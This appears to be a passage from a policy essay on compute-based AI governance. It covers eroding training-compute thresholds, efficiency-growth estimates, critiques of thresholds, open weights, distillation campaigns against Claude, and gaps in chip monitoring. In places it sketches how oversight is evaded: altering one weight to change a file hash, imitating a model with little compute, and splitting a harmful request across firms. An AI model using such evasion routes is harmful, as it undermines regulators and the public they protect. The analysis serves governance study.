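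Compute accounting would reveal a company that used far more computing per answer for millions of users, but not a person who did so for one important question. If a 400-billion-parameter model normally writes 1,000 tokens to answer a question, giving it 10,000 times as much computing takes about six H100-hours.

Governments could close these gaps only by monitoring small machines as well as data centres. Shavit rejects this as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", because it would mean policing people's personal computers. Other laws therefore have to deal with misuse of small-scale computing.

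### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

The amount of work that counts as small also changes over time. Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, then:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *r*^*t*

At a threefold improvement each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. About a month later, a developer could reach that capability without crossing the EU threshold.

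For years, the standard estimate was threefold. Ho and colleagues derived it in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023, looking mainly at pretraining. Most newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also covers later stages of training, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a gain of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged, among the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. This measure suits the question because a regulator who sets a threshold has to consider whether later developers can match the leaders' past results with less compute. At the other extreme, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*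 finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after two years for what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | Time until it takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
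| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Epoch AI's best guess implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²³ three years later. Training would then occupy 100 H100s for 29 days instead of 100,000, and 100 is far too few for Baker and colleagues' methods. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, training to the same capability after three years would still occupy 1,000 H100s for more than three months.

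The evidence behind all these rates is weak. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Gains may also be smaller for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* experimentally compares older and newer designs and finds that much of the newer designs' advantage depends on the amount of compute. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

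*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data brought a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these make a 44-fold gain over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The formula applies the same rate at every scale, so it probably exaggerates how soon a group with very few chips could match today's leaders.

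Progress may have accelerated in 2026. Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on code from the company's own codebase in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

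The slope doesn't justify multiplying the efficiency estimates by seven, because loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when it uses compute better, and the slope doesn't separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. This fits the history fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. If gw is right, part of the acceleration was a one-time gain. The new data make the slow estimates less plausible, but tenfold a year still seems a reasonable central figure.

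A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A regulator could examine dozens of unremarkable models and still miss an efficient one just below the threshold.

### Hooker's case against thresholds

Hooker considers compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. None of the policies that use 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ includes a justification for that number. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176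 billion.

Hooker also shows that counting operations leaves out a lot. Two models can have identical training compute even if only one has had safety training. A product may combine several models that each fall below the threshold, and the policies did not specify whether to add their compute together.

Most of her comparisons set a newer small model against an older large one. They show that efficiency improves over time, but compute could still matter a lot among models built in the same year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is still the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

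Supporters of thresholds accept many of these criticisms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that progress in hardware and software will gradually weaken many compute rules, not just thresholds. The main defence, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* attributes to Heim and Koessler, is that training compute serves only as an initial filter to select which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says thresholds alone are not enough and treats capability tests as a supplement to the filter.

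*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a threshold that filters models poorly does little harm when the duty it triggers is light. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to fill in a registration form. The paper argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the thresholds, because nobody examines models the filter lets through. The defence also becomes weaker as the penalties grow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against using compute thresholds to decide high-stakes questions directly. A law that forbids any run above 10²⁵ FLOP without approval, and cuts off the chips of developers who disobey, comes close to doing that. Such a law would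 be easier to justify if approval depended on the model's tested abilities.

Hooker would replace fixed compute thresholds with one that adjusts each year to catch a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Catching a set percentage would control the regulator's workload. But a rule set at the top 5% of models would catch that share and exempt the rest, whether no models that year were dangerous or many were.

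*Training Compute Thresholds* favors "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms had become ten times as efficient since a law took effect, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 10²⁶. That would correct for erosion, but the regulator would need to know how efficient each developer's secret methods are, and experts cannot agree even on the industry average to within a factor of ten.

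### Published and imitated models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up control of the model, and regulators lose most of their control over it too. Shavit points out that people can then copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. A cloud provider could refuse to load any file whose hash matches a banned model, but changing a single weight would give the file a new hash.

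Since January 2026, the most capable models with downloadable weights have trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That figure describes general ability, so a particular dangerous skill might take more or less time to spread. Forecasts about such skills have been unreliable. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks.

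Competitors can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by sending it large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The industry loosely calls this distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

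Training a model to imitate another model's answers leaves little evidence in chip records. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training on that much text would take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-R1 does. This is 0.2% of the EU threshold, and 100 H100s could do it in a week. Anthropic's own chips produced the answers, so even a perfect account of their use would show only that the company had been serving customers. Anthropic found the campaigns to copy Claude by comparing network addresses, account details and patterns in the questions.

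Epoch AI tentatively estimates that imitation cuts the compute a competitor needs several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Small copies lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics test, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Developers who want strong reasoning probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

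Sources disagree about whether imitation strengthens or weakens the case for controlling chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, suggests that the practice could undercut American restrictions. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping imitators, replies that copying at scale also requires advanced chips. The calculation above only partly supports Anthropic, because it takes many chips to build a strong model and improve it afterwards but few to train it on the answers. The more serious problem for safety rules is that an imitation probably won't keep the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warns.

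### Chips and countries outside the system

Unregistered runs could still use older chips that lack monitoring features. Shavit thinks these chips may matter less as newer ones become much faster. That is true for tracking the world's largest runs, but better algorithms make the older chips more useful every year. For example, 10,000 unregistered H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold in a year, a run of that size will then be able to reach a capability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

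Developers may also be able to spread training over many small sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives this as another reason to doubt thresholds, and Hooker thinks such training may be infeasible to trace when the machines belong to many people. If slow connections caused no losses, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would take about 3,200 H100s or 10,000 gaming cards.

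In practice, slow connections would raise those numbers. A project that recruits thousands of volunteers would also be hard to keep secret, and a government could hold its organisers responsible. A single company that quietly filled many small rooms with chips would be harder to find.

Countries that stay outside an agreement are a larger problem, because they can build big clusters openly and refuse inspections. Other countries can still slow them down by withholding chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. That is a company's forecast, not a measured effect, but it suggests that chips still constrain even a developer accused of imitation.

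Such a delay gives the members of an agreement limited time. Suppose they stop at a certain level of capability and an outsider has a tenth of their compute. The outsider could reach the same level in about a year if efficiency improves tenfold a year, or in about two years if it improves threefold a year. It could then publish the weights, and the members' citizens could download them. An agreement to stop development would therefore have to include every country with substantial compute or be temporary.

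### Decisions, uses and company culture

Some of the most important conduct uses no compute. Suppose a secure enclave tests the right model and signs a result showing that the model can help people make weapons. The company's directors read the result and release the model anyway. Every compute check has succeeded, because the declarations were accurate and the test was genuine. The release would be a violation only if a law made release conditional on the test result, and a court would have to judge any excuse.

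Baker and colleagues list reports that AI companies have fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, given safety culture a low priority, suppressed whistleblowers, published safety frameworks without commitments, and rushed products to market. An auditor could check the first of these from compute records if the company had promised a share of its chips to safety work. Compute records would reveal little about the others, which would appear in contracts, emails and the experience of employees.

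How customers use a model is almost as hard to see. A security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about the same software flaw, and the chips do the same work for both. Filters can catch obviously harmful requests, but a careful criminal could split the task into innocent-looking questions and send them to several companies.

Ordinary business uses can also cause harm. For example, a bank might let an approved model reject loan applications without human review. As Hooker argues, risk depends on the whole system around a model, including its tools and the people who rely on it. Banking and medical regulators are better placed to examine such uses than an inspector who counts chips.

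### Does measuring compute draw effort away from other risks?

Hooker invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This could happen with compute in several ways. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to find methods that use less compute. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that limiting pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the delay to find better ways to train.

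OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show that this alternative exists. Lorica points out that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. But no limit on pretraining loss was in force, so the example does not show that such a limit would push companies toward this alternative.

Regulators might also neglect what they can't measure. Hooker describes a severe shortage of technical staff in government. If an agency assigned its few experts to audit chip logs, it would have fewer to question a company's safety case. Inside companies, managers might reward teams for meeting audited targets and let other safety work decline.

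These arguments from incentives are plausible, but Hooker, Lorica and Hyperdimensional do not measure how much effort would shift. Regulators could get early evidence from the training runs that developers report. If an unusual number were around 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, developers would probably be adjusting their plans to avoid it. Embedded evaluators could compare how many people worked on unmeasured safety problems before and after a new rule.

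But verification might also encourage safety work that nobody audits. Baker and colleagues argue that competition leads companies and countries to cut corners, and that verified rules would give them more confidence that rivals won't exploit their caution. A company that knows its competitors cannot secretly start a larger training run may feel able to spend longer on this unaudited work.

### Time to prepare defences

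The best reply to most of these gaps is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models. Shavit suggests that frontier training runs produce the new abilities that society most needs time to adapt to, and that these runs are also the most likely to need large numbers of chips that inspectors can monitor. Overseeing these runs would then give warning before the same abilities became cheap to develop. For example, if a registered model proved able to break into widely used software, engineers could repair the flaws before criminals had a similar model.

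How long the warning lasts depends on what happens to the weights. Suppose an ability first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP, and defenders have time to prepare until a group with 100 H100s can reproduce it in a month. They would have about six years if efficiency improves threefold per year, three years if it improves tenfold, and less than two if it improves fiftyfold. If another developer matches the model and publishes its weights after four months, defenders have only four months.

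Compute oversight can be useful even where it cannot enforce a permanent ban. A government could require developers to delay publishing the weights of a model with a new dangerous ability, and to give defenders early access. The delay reduces the danger only if people use it to repair software, prepare hospitals or strengthen other defences, and records of AI chips will not show whether they have done so.
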